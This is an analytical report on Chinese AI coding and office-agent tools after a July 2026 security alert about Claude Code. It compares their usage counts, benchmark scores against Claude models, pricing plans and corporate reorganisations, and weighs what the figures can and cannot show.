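The largest figure in the July coverage is for Tencent's WorkBuddy, which is not mainly for programmers. It received 20.97 million visits in June 2026, according to an Analysys ranking of 17 Chinese office agents that TMTPost described on 22 July. It had received a little over 8 million in March, the month of its release, so its monthly visits had grown to about two and a half times that number before the alert.

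Analysys counted visits to web pages from desktop computers, which is a particularly unsuitable measure for coding tools because most of them run as programs on the user's computer or inside an editor. A programmer who installed Trae in January and has worked in the desktop program ever since may add no visits, while one person who opens WorkBuddy's site every working day adds more than 20 a month.

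The Chinese edition of the Trae IDE came second in the ranking. TMTPost's article does not give Trae's total, but it must have been between 7.88 million and about 13.1 million visits, because Alibaba's office agent, QoderWork, was third with 7.88 million and WorkBuddy had more than the second and third products combined. Jiang Qingyun, the agent developer whom TMTPost interviewed, found Trae's position in the list "a bit awkward", since it competes with Cursor, not office software.

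Alibaba's entries include QoderWork, an office agent, but not the Qoder editor, so this ranking can't be used to compare Qoder with Trae, a code editor. CodeBuddy ranks below third, so it had fewer than 7.88 million visits.

Tencent's four products received a total of 32.62 million visits, ByteDance's two 14.41 million and Alibaba's two 9.19 million, according to TMTPost. This almost reverses IDC's order, in which Alibaba earned about seven times as much as Tencent. The reversal could be because the two rankings cover different products and periods, and because many WorkBuddy users, according to Jiang, were still on free allowances or buying small amounts of credit.

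A large employer can also easily raise its own product's visit count. QoderWork trailed WorkBuddy by 13.09 million visits, and Alibaba's 131,462 full-time employees could have closed that gap with about 100 extra visits each that month, or a little over three a day. TMTPost's August article mistakenly gives the figure as 3.2 a month instead of 3.2 a day. Three extra visits a day is a lot for a casual user but not for someone who works with the product all day, so a company that ordered its staff to adopt its own tool could noticeably change its place in such a ranking.

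### Why the figures do not form one ranking

| Product | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae | More than 6 million | Registered users, worldwide | End of 2025 |
| Trae | 1.6 million | Monthly active users, worldwide | End of 2025 |
| Qoder | More than 5 million | Users, undefined, worldwide | July 2026 |
| WorkBuddy | 20.97 million | Desktop web visits in a month | June 2026 |
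| QoderWork | 7.88 million | Desktop web visits in a month | June 2026 |
| Alibaba's coding tools | About 190 million yuan | Separate subscriptions in China | Whole of 2025 |

An engineer at Alibaba might have opened a Trae account in 2025 and soon stopped using it. She now writes code only in Qoder, because her employer requires it, and at home she opens WorkBuddy's website twice a day to organise her accounts. ByteDance would count her as a registered user but not an active one. Alibaba could count her as a Qoder user, although she has never paid for it and adds nothing to IDC's revenue figures. Analysys would record about 60 visits to WorkBuddy a month. A single table of "users" that combined these counts would make WorkBuddy look 60 times as popular with her as Qoder.

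Converting one measure into another does not make the figures comparable. Alibaba's 190 million yuan is revenue from China in 2025, while Qoder's 5 million users are worldwide and counted in July 2026, so dividing the two, which gives 38 yuan per user, does not show what a typical customer pays. Each figure is useful mainly for comparison with a later one for the same product, counted in the same way.

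The July coverage gives no baseline figure for ZCode's use. Huxiu reports usage figures for CodeBuddy and Comate but not for ZCode, and IDC's ranking lists CodeGeeX as Zhipu's product. Zhipu could therefore gain many ZCode users from the alert without any change in these figures.

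## Capability and price compared with Claude Code

When the NVDB issued its alert in July 2026, Zhipu's newest model was far behind Anthropic's on difficult programming work. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released the same month, tests agents on 74 tasks in a terminal. GLM-5.2, the model for which Zhipu had just rebuilt ZCode, completed 5.1 per cent of them, while Claude Fable 5 completed 33.8 per cent, according to Terminal-Bench. Both models ran in Claude Code, so the difference came from the models and not the tool. Five weeks after the alert, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which came much closer to Anthropic's model.

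### GLM and Qwen against Claude

Two tests from the second half of 2026 include both Claude and Chinese models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, the August revision of the July test, has 66 tasks after its makers removed eight and revised 20. The agent has to write and debug code, set up computer systems and recover when something fails. Harbor and the Laude Institute host the test with support from the AI data company Snorkel AI. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* shows that GLM and Qwen ran in Claude Code, as the Claude models did.

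The other test is narrower and closer to everyday work. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, publishes results for models that attempt each of 21 real tasks three times. One task is to fix an "open redirect", a flaw that lets an attacker use a link to a trusted site to send visitors somewhere else.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cost of the whole Terminal-Bench run | Rails tasks |
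|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% | $4,700 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% | $6,200 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9% | $6,100 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5% | $7,300 | 90% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 41.8% | $2,700 | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 September | 27.0% | $4,600 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6% | $6,500 | 79% |

The Terminal-Bench scores have margins of error of three to four points either way, so GLM-5.3 was about level with Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. On the Rails tasks, GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8, which was eleven weeks older. Qwen3.8-Max was also about level with Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, about three months after Opus 4.8 came out. By late September, however, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 was 23 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

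GLM's rise from 5.1 to 41.8 per cent in a few weeks looks suspiciously large. The August revision made the test somewhat easier for some models, since Fable 5's score also rose, from 33.8 to 44.5 per cent. But Opus 4.8 gained only about two points, so most of GLM's improvement must have come from the new model. On the Rails tasks, GLM rose less between the same two versions, from 67 to 79 per cent, but GLM-5.2 already solved most of those tasks and had less room to improve.

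The gap between GLM and Claude also depends heavily on the difficulty of the work. GLM-5.3 reached 86 per cent of the best Claude score on the Rails tasks but only 65 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The Rails figure is just within the 85 to 90 per cent range where Zhang Beibei had expected switching to become worthwhile, but Zhang was referring to the share of AI-written code that programmers keep, which neither test measures. Still, these scores suggest that someone who mainly maintains ordinary websites would lose much less by changing models than someone who gives an agent long and unusual jobs.

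GLM was cheaper to run, though by less than the table suggests. Its run cost 43 per cent less than Opus 5.5's, but it also solved fewer tasks. Dividing each total by the score gives the cost of one percentage point:

Opus 5.5: $4,700 ÷ 64.8 = about $73

GLM-5.3: $2,700 ÷ 41.8 = about $65

Qwen3.8-Max: $4,600 ÷ 27.0 = about $170

By this measure, GLM was about 11 per cent cheaper than Claude, and Qwen was more than twice as expensive. Failed attempts also use tokens, and GLM used slightly more tokens than Opus 5.5, 8.7 billion against 8.0 billion. The comparison is rough because the models ran at very high effort settings on tasks they often failed. On easier work, where both models usually succeed, GLM's lower price per token would matter more. The cheapest strong model on the leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 58.2 per cent for about $600.

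### Alibaba's own figures for Qwen4-Max

Alibaba and Zhipu both released new flagship models in November 2026, too late to be included in those two sets of results. Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max on 16 November and made it available in Qoder. It claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Stan (2026) points out in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba produced the scores itself and that its charts are less favourable to the model than its summary. Alibaba also compared the model with Fable 5.1 rather than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released a week before the announcement.

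Alibaba's best result was on DeepSWE, a test by the company Datacurve. It has 113 programming tasks based on 91 active open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A program checks what the finished software does, regardless of how the code is written. In the earlier password email example, any solution that sent exactly one correct email after each successful reset could pass.

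Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. The 1.5-point difference is less than two of the 113 tasks, so this is practically a tie. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that every model on the public leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, and goes through the full set of tasks four times. If Alibaba used the same method, its result measures the model alone and does not show how well Qwen4-Max works in Qoder or Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

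Qwen4-Max did worse on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even in Alibaba's own charts. It scored 48.5, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 and 59.6 for Opus 5.5. Alibaba's score for Opus 5.5 is about five points below the score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which is more than the margin of error. Alibaba may have used a different tool or a lower effort setting. Against the higher score, Qwen4-Max would trail by 16 points instead of 11. Even so, it did far better than Qwen3.8-Max had in September. The two tests suggest that Alibaba had nearly caught up in changing code in an existing project, but was still behind in the wider work of operating a computer, which coding agents also do.

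Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model is offered through the GLM Coding Plan and has visual understanding. A coding agent can use this ability to look at a screenshot of the page it has just built. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) reports that GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship with a "LoopTransformer" design. Such designs pass the text through the same group of layers several times, so a smaller model can do more computation. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion, is in that range, but a coding score would be a better basis for comparing the two.

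### Doubao, Hunyuan and the open-weight gap

Neither Terminal-Bench 4.0's leaderboard nor the Rails results include a model from ByteDance or Tencent. The most specific claim about Doubao comes from ByteDance's launch of Doubao 2.1 Pro on 23 June 2026. The headline of 智东西's *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) describes the model as equal to Claude Opus 4.7 in programming, but the article describes it only as close. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 in May and released the stronger Fable 5 two weeks before ByteDance's event. ByteDance was therefore claiming to be close to a Claude model at least one generation old, and independent results later showed GLM and Qwen in a similar position.

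At the same event, ByteDance introduced Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a model for heavy users of coding tools and agents. It promised to update the model two to four times a month. If ByteDance kept to that schedule, any test of the model would soon be out of date, and programmers might notice changes not yet reflected in leaderboard scores.

Tencent had featured DeepSeek in the Chinese edition of CodeBuddy, so DeepSeek's results give some indication of CodeBuddy's capability even though there are none for Tencent's Hunyuan. The only DeepSeek model in the August Rails results, V4 Flash, solved 65 per cent of the tasks, slightly fewer than GLM-5.2. "Flash" usually means a small, cheap version, so DeepSeek's larger models may well do better.

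The strongest Chinese model in these comparisons was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot, which is not one of the four companies. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His estimate does not cover Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba has not released its weights, and it does not show how Doubao or Hunyuan compare with the closed models.

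Kimi's performance matters to users of the four tools because several of them accept other companies' models. Trae's Chinese edition already included Kimi models in June, so a programmer could switch from Claude Code to ByteDance's tool and use another company's model that was close to Claude's standard. In the August Rails results, the earlier Kimi K3 solved only one fewer of the 63 runs than Claude Opus 5. TMTPost, citing the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE, reported in August that the overall scores of the leading Chinese models were within single digits of each other. If so, the choice between Chinese tools depended more on their features, price and fit with the customer's other software than on whose model was best.

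### Tests of the tools themselves

IDC, the market research firm behind the ranking of 2025 revenue, has also tested the tools. IDC's *China AI* (2025), a November 2025 presentation, scores 12 coding tools out of ten for C++ and Java. Amazon's Kiro is first on the C++ list, followed by Qoder, Trae and Baidu's Comate, with CodeBuddy sixth and Zhipu's CodeGeeX seventh. In Java, Qoder is ahead of Kiro, Trae is again third, and CodeBuddy is fifth.

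If IDC listed the tools from best to worst, Qoder did well in Java, the main language of most Chinese developers. But the chart does not include Claude Code, so it does not show how Qoder compares with it. The chart is also more than a year old. IDC tested Zhipu's CodeGeeX because Zhipu had not yet released ZCode, and Trae and Qoder have since changed their features and models.

Gartner named Alibaba a "Challenger" in its 20 May 2026 assessment of companies that make coding agents for large organisations, according to Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents*. Gartner rates companies on how well they deliver their products and how complete their plans for the market are. Challengers rate high on delivery and lower on plans, while Leaders rate high on both. Alibaba's announcement does not include Gartner's ratings of Anthropic or of any Chinese company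 besides Alibaba.

Gartner's definition of this market includes the needs of large software departments, such as control over what employees can do and connections to existing systems. A bank may reasonably care more about these than about a few points on Terminal-Bench. The assessment is evidence that Gartner took Alibaba seriously as a supplier before the alert, but it doesn't show whether Qoder's agent writes better or worse code than Claude Code.

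Alibaba says Qoder passed 5 million users nine months after its launch, which would have been around May 2026. The figure of "more than 5 million" that Chinese news sites reported in July therefore probably predates the alert.

Neither IDC nor Gartner provides a direct comparison of Claude Code and a Chinese tool on the same tasks. The benchmarks don't provide one either, because Terminal-Bench ran GLM and Qwen inside Claude Code, and DeepSWE runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Their results are useful to a programmer who keeps Claude Code and changes the model, as Zhipu's customers did. A programmer moving to ZCode would also want to know whether GLM works better there than in Claude Code, as Zhipu implies with its claim to have tuned GLM and ZCode for each other. Anyone could test this by running the same GLM model on the same tasks in both tools.

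### Why ten times faster meant only 1.6 times the output

ByteDance has published figures on its own use of Trae. Hong Dingkun, a vice-president of technology, told a conference that AI had written more than 90 per cent of the Trae team's code over the previous six months, and that it wrote code at least ten times as fast as a person. But the number of product requests completed per team member had risen by only 60 per cent. These figures come from 数码前沿阁's *字节跳动AI编程工具Trae打破模型开发局限* (2026), which dates the talk to early August. But it names the conference as Force, which ByteDance's cloud business also held on 23 June, so Hong may have spoken before the alert.

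The gap arises because writing code is only one part of the job. Somebody has to work out what the customer wants, design the change, review and test it, and agree on it with other teams. Hong said that these steps had not sped up in the same way. If they still take as long as before, it is possible to calculate how much of the original time the team spent writing code. Calling that share *f*, and assuming that AI made this part exactly ten times faster:

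1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 10) = 1.6

*f* = about 0.42

A feature that used to take ten working days would have needed about 4.2 days of coding and 5.8 days of other work. AI cuts the coding to less than half a day, but the other work takes as long as before, so the feature still takes more than six days. Even an agent that wrote code instantly could not raise output above about 1.7 times the old level unless the team also shortened the other steps. The real proportions may differ, because people still wrote some of the code and AI may have made reviewing it slower.

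The same arithmetic applies to a company considering whether to replace Claude Code. If a domestic agent made coding five times faster instead of ten, the team's output would still be 1.5 times its original level, compared with 1.6 for the faster agent. The company can therefore accept a noticeably slower agent with little loss of output. It has more reason to worry about an agent that makes more mistakes, because people have to find and fix them during the steps that AI has not made faster.

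ByteDance also tested how much repair AI-written code needs. It gave one real, moderately complicated business request to three leading models, each paired with three frameworks. Each of the nine combinations attempted the request 100 times with the same instructions. More than 80 per cent of the 900 results worked as intended, but they scored much lower for ease of use, speed, compatibility and maintainability. The models handled errors badly, ignored components the company already had, broke its coding rules or risked damaging existing functions.

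Benchmarks such as DeepSWE grade agents largely by checking whether the software works, and that kind of check would miss many of these faults. Hong said that ByteDance raised the code's readiness score from between 40 and 50 to 80 by cleaning up old code and giving the models better background information, rules about the software's structure and records of the team's knowledge. These changes don't require a better model and would presumably help Claude Code too, so the experiment is not evidence that Trae is the better tool.

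Hong's other figures cover the whole company. In a year, AI's contribution to ByteDance's code grew more than sixfold and its coding tools' token use grew fivefold, while the rate at which code was merged into the company's projects a little more than doubled. He warned that good-looking data did not mean the work had been done well. ByteDance sells Trae and had an incentive to advertise only the 90 per cent figure, which makes the modest 1.6 figure more believable. But the 1.6 figure comes only from the team that builds the tool, and Hong gave no comparable figure for programmers using Claude Code.

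### From free use to paid plans

In November 2025 IDC described the Chinese companies' approach as a low-price strategy, with subscriptions at around 20 yuan a month, or about $3. Many programmers paid nothing at all. That changed during the first seven months of 2026, as TMTPost's chronology shows:

- **February:** Zhipu raised its API prices, and ByteDance changed how it charged for Trae.
- **May:** Alibaba ended Qoder's long free offer, and Tencent raised the price of its enterprise subscriptions.
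- **June:** ByteDance introduced a paid professional plan for its Doubao assistant.
- **July:** Tencent added a more expensive plan for individuals, and Moonshot reduced Kimi's free allowance and changed its prices.

Most of these changes came before the NVDB's alert, so the companies were not simply taking advantage of programmers who had lost Claude Code. They may have had little choice, because agents need so much computing power. ByteDance's token use for coding had grown fivefold in a year. The alert came just as the Chinese alternatives were losing one of their main attractions.

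Trae kept a generous free plan in China. In June 2026, free users had the full editor, SOLO mode and 15 models, including versions of Doubao, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, according to *TRAE*, an independent price list on token-plan.pages.dev. The paid plans mainly offered faster service. Each "express" pass let a user skip the queue for one task on ByteDance's servers, and higher plans let users run more tasks at once.

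| Trae plan in China, June 2026 | Monthly price (yuan) | Express passes a month | Cloud tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | None | 2 |
| Pro | 99 (59 for new users) | 100 | 10 |
| Pro+ | 239 | 300 | 10 |
| Ultra | 699 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Express Unlimited | 1,999 (1,399 on offer) | Unlimited | 20 |

In August, 数码前沿阁 described a different arrangement. One user reported paying 89 yuan a month for 4,000 credits, and 50 yuan for each additional 1,000. ByteDance may have replaced the passes with credits over the summer, or the user may have been on another plan. The difference matters to heavy users because a pass costs the same for a short task or a long one, whereas credits normally run down faster when the agent does more work.

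Alibaba says that companies provide more than 70 per cent of Qoder's revenue. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so the published price of a personal plan may be a poor guide to what a bank pays for a thousand programmers to use Qoder.

### What a month's work costs

Trae's credits give the simplest example. The user in August spent about 1,500 credits on a small web application, from the first request to the finished product. A freelancer who built one such application a week would need 6,000 credits a month. The subscription covers the first 4,000, and the other 2,000 cost 100 yuan:

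89 + (2 × 50) = 189 yuan, or about $27

The user found this "a bit expensive", though most clients would pay far more for four applications. A more patient user could try doing the same work on the free plan described in June, waiting in the queue when necessary.

For a full-time programmer, counting tokens makes more sense. Suppose she gives an agent three jobs on each of 22 working days, and each job takes 40 steps, for a total of 2,640 steps a month. As in the earlier example of Zhipu's credits, each step sends the model 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 new ones, and the model writes 1,000.

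ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. At those prices, one step costs 0.18 yuan, two-thirds of it for cached input. The month costs about 475 yuan ($68), or half that with the smaller Doubao 2.1 Turbo. ByteDance says that Doubao 2.1 Pro is nearly 80 per cent cheaper overall than Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. If so, the same month with Claude would cost a little under 2,400 yuan, or about $340.

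Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. If Alibaba charged the full price for cached text, the month's use would cost $428, more than the estimate for Claude. With the 80 per cent discount that ByteDance gives, it would cost $111. The price of cached text, which launch announcements often leave out, can matter more to users of coding agents than the headline prices. The cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs. Alibaba says the average cost of a task in its own Work360 test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

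A subscription is often cheaper for someone who works this much, as long as the allowance lasts. Under Zhipu's October formula, the programmer's three daily jobs would use about 2,740 credits, or 13,700 in a five-day week. The Lite plan allowed 10,000 a week, so she would run out on Thursday unless she did more than half the work during off-peak hours, when credits went twice as far. In 2025 Anthropic also set five-hour and weekly limits for Claude subscribers, so she would still have to plan around an allowance if she switched to GLM.

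Shorter jobs cost much less. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed all 63 runs of the Rails test for $75, or about $1.19 a run, typically taking five and a half minutes each. If the programmer's 66 jobs a month were like those, even one of Anthropic's strongest models would cost her only about $79. A company whose programmers mostly make small repairs would save much less money by leaving Claude than ByteDance's figure of 80 per cent suggests.

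Official prices are also a weaker guide to what people paid in China than elsewhere, because few people there paid Anthropic directly. Trae's paid plan, at 89 yuan (about $13), was cheaper than both Claude's $100-a-month subscription in 2026 and Anthropic's cheapest plan with Claude Code in 2025, which cost $20. But some unauthorised sellers charged as little as $12 for the $100 subscription, so Trae was no cheaper for programmers willing to buy from them, although Anthropic could close a resold account at any time.

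## What happened to the tools after the alert, July to December 2026

Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy had 6.58 million desktop users in July 2026 and ByteDance's TraeWork had 1.90 million, according to figures attributed to QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use. These totals are weak evidence of a move to domestic tools after the NVDB's alert that month. Both products serve office staff as well as programmers, and a July total cannot show growth without a June total counted in the same way.

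### Two counts of WorkBuddy in July

AI产品榜, which ranks AI products, put WorkBuddy's monthly desktop users much higher, at 11.15 million in July, according to 东方财富网's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万 WorkBuddy与百度搭子名列前二* (2026). Baidu's office agent, 百度搭子, came second with 6.74 million.

The two counts of WorkBuddy differ by 4.57 million people, more than twice TraeWork's total audience in the QuestMobile figures. The firms may define a user differently or use different samples. Comparing a low June figure from one firm with a high July figure from the other could falsely suggest a surge in users.

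Analysys's ranking of web visits includes June, the month before the alert. The Chinese edition of the Trae IDE had 12.79 million visits that month, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯WorkBuddy单月访问量破2000万，领先中国PC端AI原生办公智能体* (2026). A later count by the same method would show whether visits had risen, but it would cover a broader product because ByteDance has since merged the IDE with TraeWork.

### Ten million daily users in November

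On 18 November Tencent announced that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users. If QuestMobile's July count was right, WorkBuddy's monthly users had grown by at least half since then, because a product has at least as many monthly users as daily users. If AI产品榜's count was right, they may have grown much less. Tencent may also have included people who use WorkBuddy on their phones.

The company disclosed WorkBuddy's revenue for the first time too. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the previous seven days' revenue was equivalent to more than $500 million a year, according to 虎嗅网's *小微日活3000万* (2026). To reach that rate, Tencent had to take in about $9.6 million during the week:

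$500 million ÷ 365 × 7 = $9.6 million

The week was a favourable one to choose because Tencent had released its Hy4 model on 4 November and a period of free use ended on 15 November. Lau's figure was also gross revenue, before any payments to the makers of other models that run in WorkBuddy. Third-quarter revenue was more than five times second-quarter revenue, which is better evidence of growth than one week in November, though Tencent had released the product only in March.

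Three minutes before Tencent's call with analysts, ByteDance announced figures for Doubao Work, the office agent it had launched in August. 虎嗅网's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) reports that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan in annualised revenue from corporate customers. Tencent's $500 million is about 3.55 billion yuan, but that figure is not limited to corporate customers, so the gap between the two companies in that market may be smaller than the gap between these figures.

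WorkBuddy's annualised revenue was also about three times IDC's 2026 forecast for China's entire AI coding market. IDC defines that market narrowly, but the comparison shows that office agents could easily outweigh coding tools in any combined total.

Tencent called WorkBuddy China's most-used AI product, according to the headline of 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度股东应占盈利636亿元 称WorkBuddy已成为中国使用量最高AI产品* (2026). Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, based the claim on token usage rather than the number of users. Another Tencent AI product, Xiaowei, had 30 million daily users, three times as many as WorkBuddy.

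WorkBuddy used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million per daily user. The full-time programmer in the earlier cost example, who gives an agent three long jobs a day, would use about 12.7 million. Few office workers are likely to need that much, so a minority of very heavy users probably use most of the tokens. Lau said some customers spent as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. Some of them may be programmers, but the 虎嗅网 article leaves open what they used WorkBuddy for.

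CodeBuddy also received the Hy4 model, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). None of these November figures measures CodeBuddy, the Qoder editor or ZCode, so they leave out programmers who switched from Claude Code to one of those tools.

Evidence from developer forums is limited. TMTPost reported in August that users of two Chinese forums, Juejin and CSDN, mentioned WorkBuddy and Trae more often than Alibaba's products when discussing AI office tools. It did not give the number of posts or separate recommendations from complaints.

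### Employers after 10 July

Alibaba and Ant remain the clearest examples of employers that restricted Claude Code. It is uncertain how many others followed. Companies usually send such orders only to their staff, and outsiders learn of them through leaks, so a bank or ministry could have banned the program without announcing it.

According to TMTPost, Alibaba's ban was meant to gradually reduce the company's dependence on foreign models, a goal that goes well beyond the NVDB's advice. A company without its own coding tool had less reason to be so strict, especially if its programmers would have to learn another tool mid-project.

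### Continued use of Claude Code

Jiang Qingyun's remark that professional developers preferred to pay for Claude Code or Codex appeared two weeks after the alert. Jiang was only one developer and may have been describing habits from before July, but evidently did not think Chinese programmers had abandoned Claude Code.

JetBrains' 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers is of limited use here because JetBrains did not publish Claude Code's share in China. Even that figure would mostly reflect the period before the alert, since the survey ran from May to July and only a little over three weeks of that period followed it.

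Cursor fell more steeply in China, from 28 to 16 per cent, than worldwide, from 18 to 12 per cent. It had been about twice as popular in China as elsewhere in 2025, according to Tai and Kulikova (2026), but had since lost most of that lead. Something specific to China was probably pushing people away from Cursor or drawing them to other tools.

Chinese developers remained interested in agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that 32 to 35 per cent of developers in East Asia, particularly China, Japan and South Korea, had agents write more than 80 per cent of their code, compared with about 16 per cent in Europe.

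Among developers worldwide whose main tool was Claude Code, the share who depended on agents was 32 per cent. Developers in those three countries were therefore about as likely to depend on agents as Claude Code users were. This is consistent with widespread use of Claude Code in China, but equally consistent with widespread use of Trae and Qoder. JetBrains does not break down the Chinese answers by tool, and it warns that people's reports of their own coding may be inaccurate.

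### Reorganisations from July to November

Chinese companies had begun merging their AI teams before the alert. Baidu merged the teams behind its coding tool Comate between January and May. Alibaba spent about half a year combining its office products, according to TMTPost. The companies wanted to reduce overlap between teams and reach a larger market than programmers alone.

On 20 July, Tencent moved parts of the team behind QClaw, another of its agents, into the cloud department that managed WorkBuddy. The announced move did not include CodeBuddy.

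On 27 July Alibaba began a limited test of Qianwen Office (千问办公), which combined QoderWork with Wukong, an agent from the workplace app DingTalk, and MuleRun, an agent for customers abroad. Chen Yusen, who had become DingTalk's chief executive in June, led the new product. QoderWork was already an office agent and the Qoder editor was a separate product, although TMTPost describes the change as a move from a coding tool to a general office platform. Alibaba had just told its engineers to use Qoder instead of Claude Code, so it had good reason to keep the editor.

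Three days later ByteDance put the product teams for its Feishu messaging app and Doubao assistant under Doubao's head, Zhao Qi. Feishu's sales and customer service staff joined the cloud business, Volcano Engine. In late August ByteDance moved the teams behind Trae and Coze, a platform for building agents, into the Doubao organisation. ITBear's *字节跳动办公AI新布局* (2026) reports that TraeWork's features would be combined with Doubao's, while the Trae IDE and CLI would continue as coding products.

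ByteDance launched Doubao Work for office tasks on 25 August, but Trae kept its office features too. On 9 October, ByteDance merged TraeWork with the coding tool, now called TraeCode. The new program has an Agent mode for managing several jobs and an IDE mode for editing and debugging code. TechNode reported that the separate TraeWork service would close on 23 October.

ByteDance explained the merger with the example of an event registration website. The work includes settling the entry rules and planning the pages before an agent writes the code, then preparing instructions afterwards. With two programs, the rules might be in TraeWork and the code in TraeCode. The merged Trae keeps documents and code changes together. 凤凰网's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026) says users could bring their chats, account data and credits with them.

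One programmer complained on Trae's forum that the new version opened in Agent mode, so they had to switch to the IDE and choose their project again before they could write code. They asked for a way to make the IDE the default, according to DoNews' *实测新版TRAE* (2026).

In the last change, ByteDance planned to turn Trae accounts into Doubao-Feishu accounts from 18 November. These accounts also work in the Doubao app, Feishu and products from ByteDance's virtual-reality brand PICO. According to DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号* (2026), ByteDance would automatically create a new account for anyone without one. The site labels the item as AI-generated, so the details may be unreliable.

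These changes make it harder to compare Trae's users before and after the alert. A person who made slides in TraeWork in September but had never opened the IDE could count as a Trae user in November. A registered-user total could be even more misleading if ByteDance counted everyone whose Doubao-Feishu account worked in Trae, whereas the 6 million registered users it reported for 2025 had accounts made for Trae.

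### A dashboard in 3 minutes 45 seconds

By October, Doubao Work and Trae could do many of the same jobs. 新立场, a Chinese business column that DoNews carries, tested both in their default modes, with the same instructions and the same 12 invented pieces of employee feedback. It asked each to build a dashboard that would work offline, with notes for a review meeting and a record of the checks carried out.

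新立场 then asked the agents to close old items, add new ones and provide a filter for overdue feedback. Changes to an item's status also had to remain after a page refresh.

| Round | Doubao Work | Trae |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Changes | 4 min | 18 min 5 s |

Both products passed a separate check of the requested functions in each round. Doubao Work was about five times as fast as Trae in the first round and four and a half times as fast in the second. Trae spent some of its extra time testing the dashboard in a browser, and it found and fixed a missing overdue label. Doubao Work did not run a browser test, but its dashboard also worked.

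DoNews reasonably concludes that a manager who needs a small tool for a meeting has little reason to open Trae. Two rounds cannot show how often Doubao Work would get away without testing. Suppose it left a serious fault in one dashboard out of every ten. If the faults occurred independently, it would still pass two rounds in a row 81 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The second round also continued the first, so the test covers only one small project. It had no real company data, user accounts or permissions. A department that used the dashboard for six months would need all of these, and a programmer might then find Trae's editor and debugging tools useful.

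新立场 did not include Claude Code in its test, so the result doesn't show Claude Code users which tool to choose. The test is more useful for understanding Trae's position inside ByteDance. If office staff can make simple programs in Doubao Work, Trae may lose some of its lighter users even as professional programmers move to it from foreign tools. Trae's total number of users could stay flat despite both changes.

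### Possible causes of the growth

The alert cannot explain WorkBuddy's early growth, which came before it. If monthly visits had kept growing as fast as they did from March to June, they would have increased almost fivefold by November even without the alert. New products rarely keep growing so fast, but a large rise after July doesn't need the alert to explain it. Alibaba's cloud business was also growing quickly before the alert. TMTPost reports that the business's revenue from selling tokens increased fifteenfold in the first five months of 2026.

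Employers' orders probably moved some programmers from Claude Code to Qoder very quickly, but even a successful ban might hardly change the user total that Alibaba advertises. If 50,000 of Alibaba's developers had never used Qoder before, they would add only 1 per cent to its 5 million users. They could have a much larger effect on daily use or token consumption, because they would be working with the tool all day.

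Anthropic's account closures had a different effect, because someone who lost access to Claude could switch to GLM inside Claude Code and become a Zhipu customer without becoming a ZCode user. The closures came at almost the same time as the bans and the alert, so their effects can't be separated in the monthly figures for June and July.

WorkBuddy provides more direct evidence that new models increased use. On Hy4's first day there, many users reached their usage limits, and Tencent raised capacity tenfold. A smaller version, Hy4 flash, followed on 16 November. In Tencent's own tests, it cost one-twentieth as much per task as Hy4. Its first-day use in WorkBuddy was ten times that of an earlier Hy4 preview.

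IT168's figures come from Tencent, and customers often try a new model only once. Still, the timing makes the releases a much more likely cause of these jumps than the warning four months earlier. Growth from new releases may slow. Lau said new American limits on overseas computing power would make the next Hunyuan model take longer to train.

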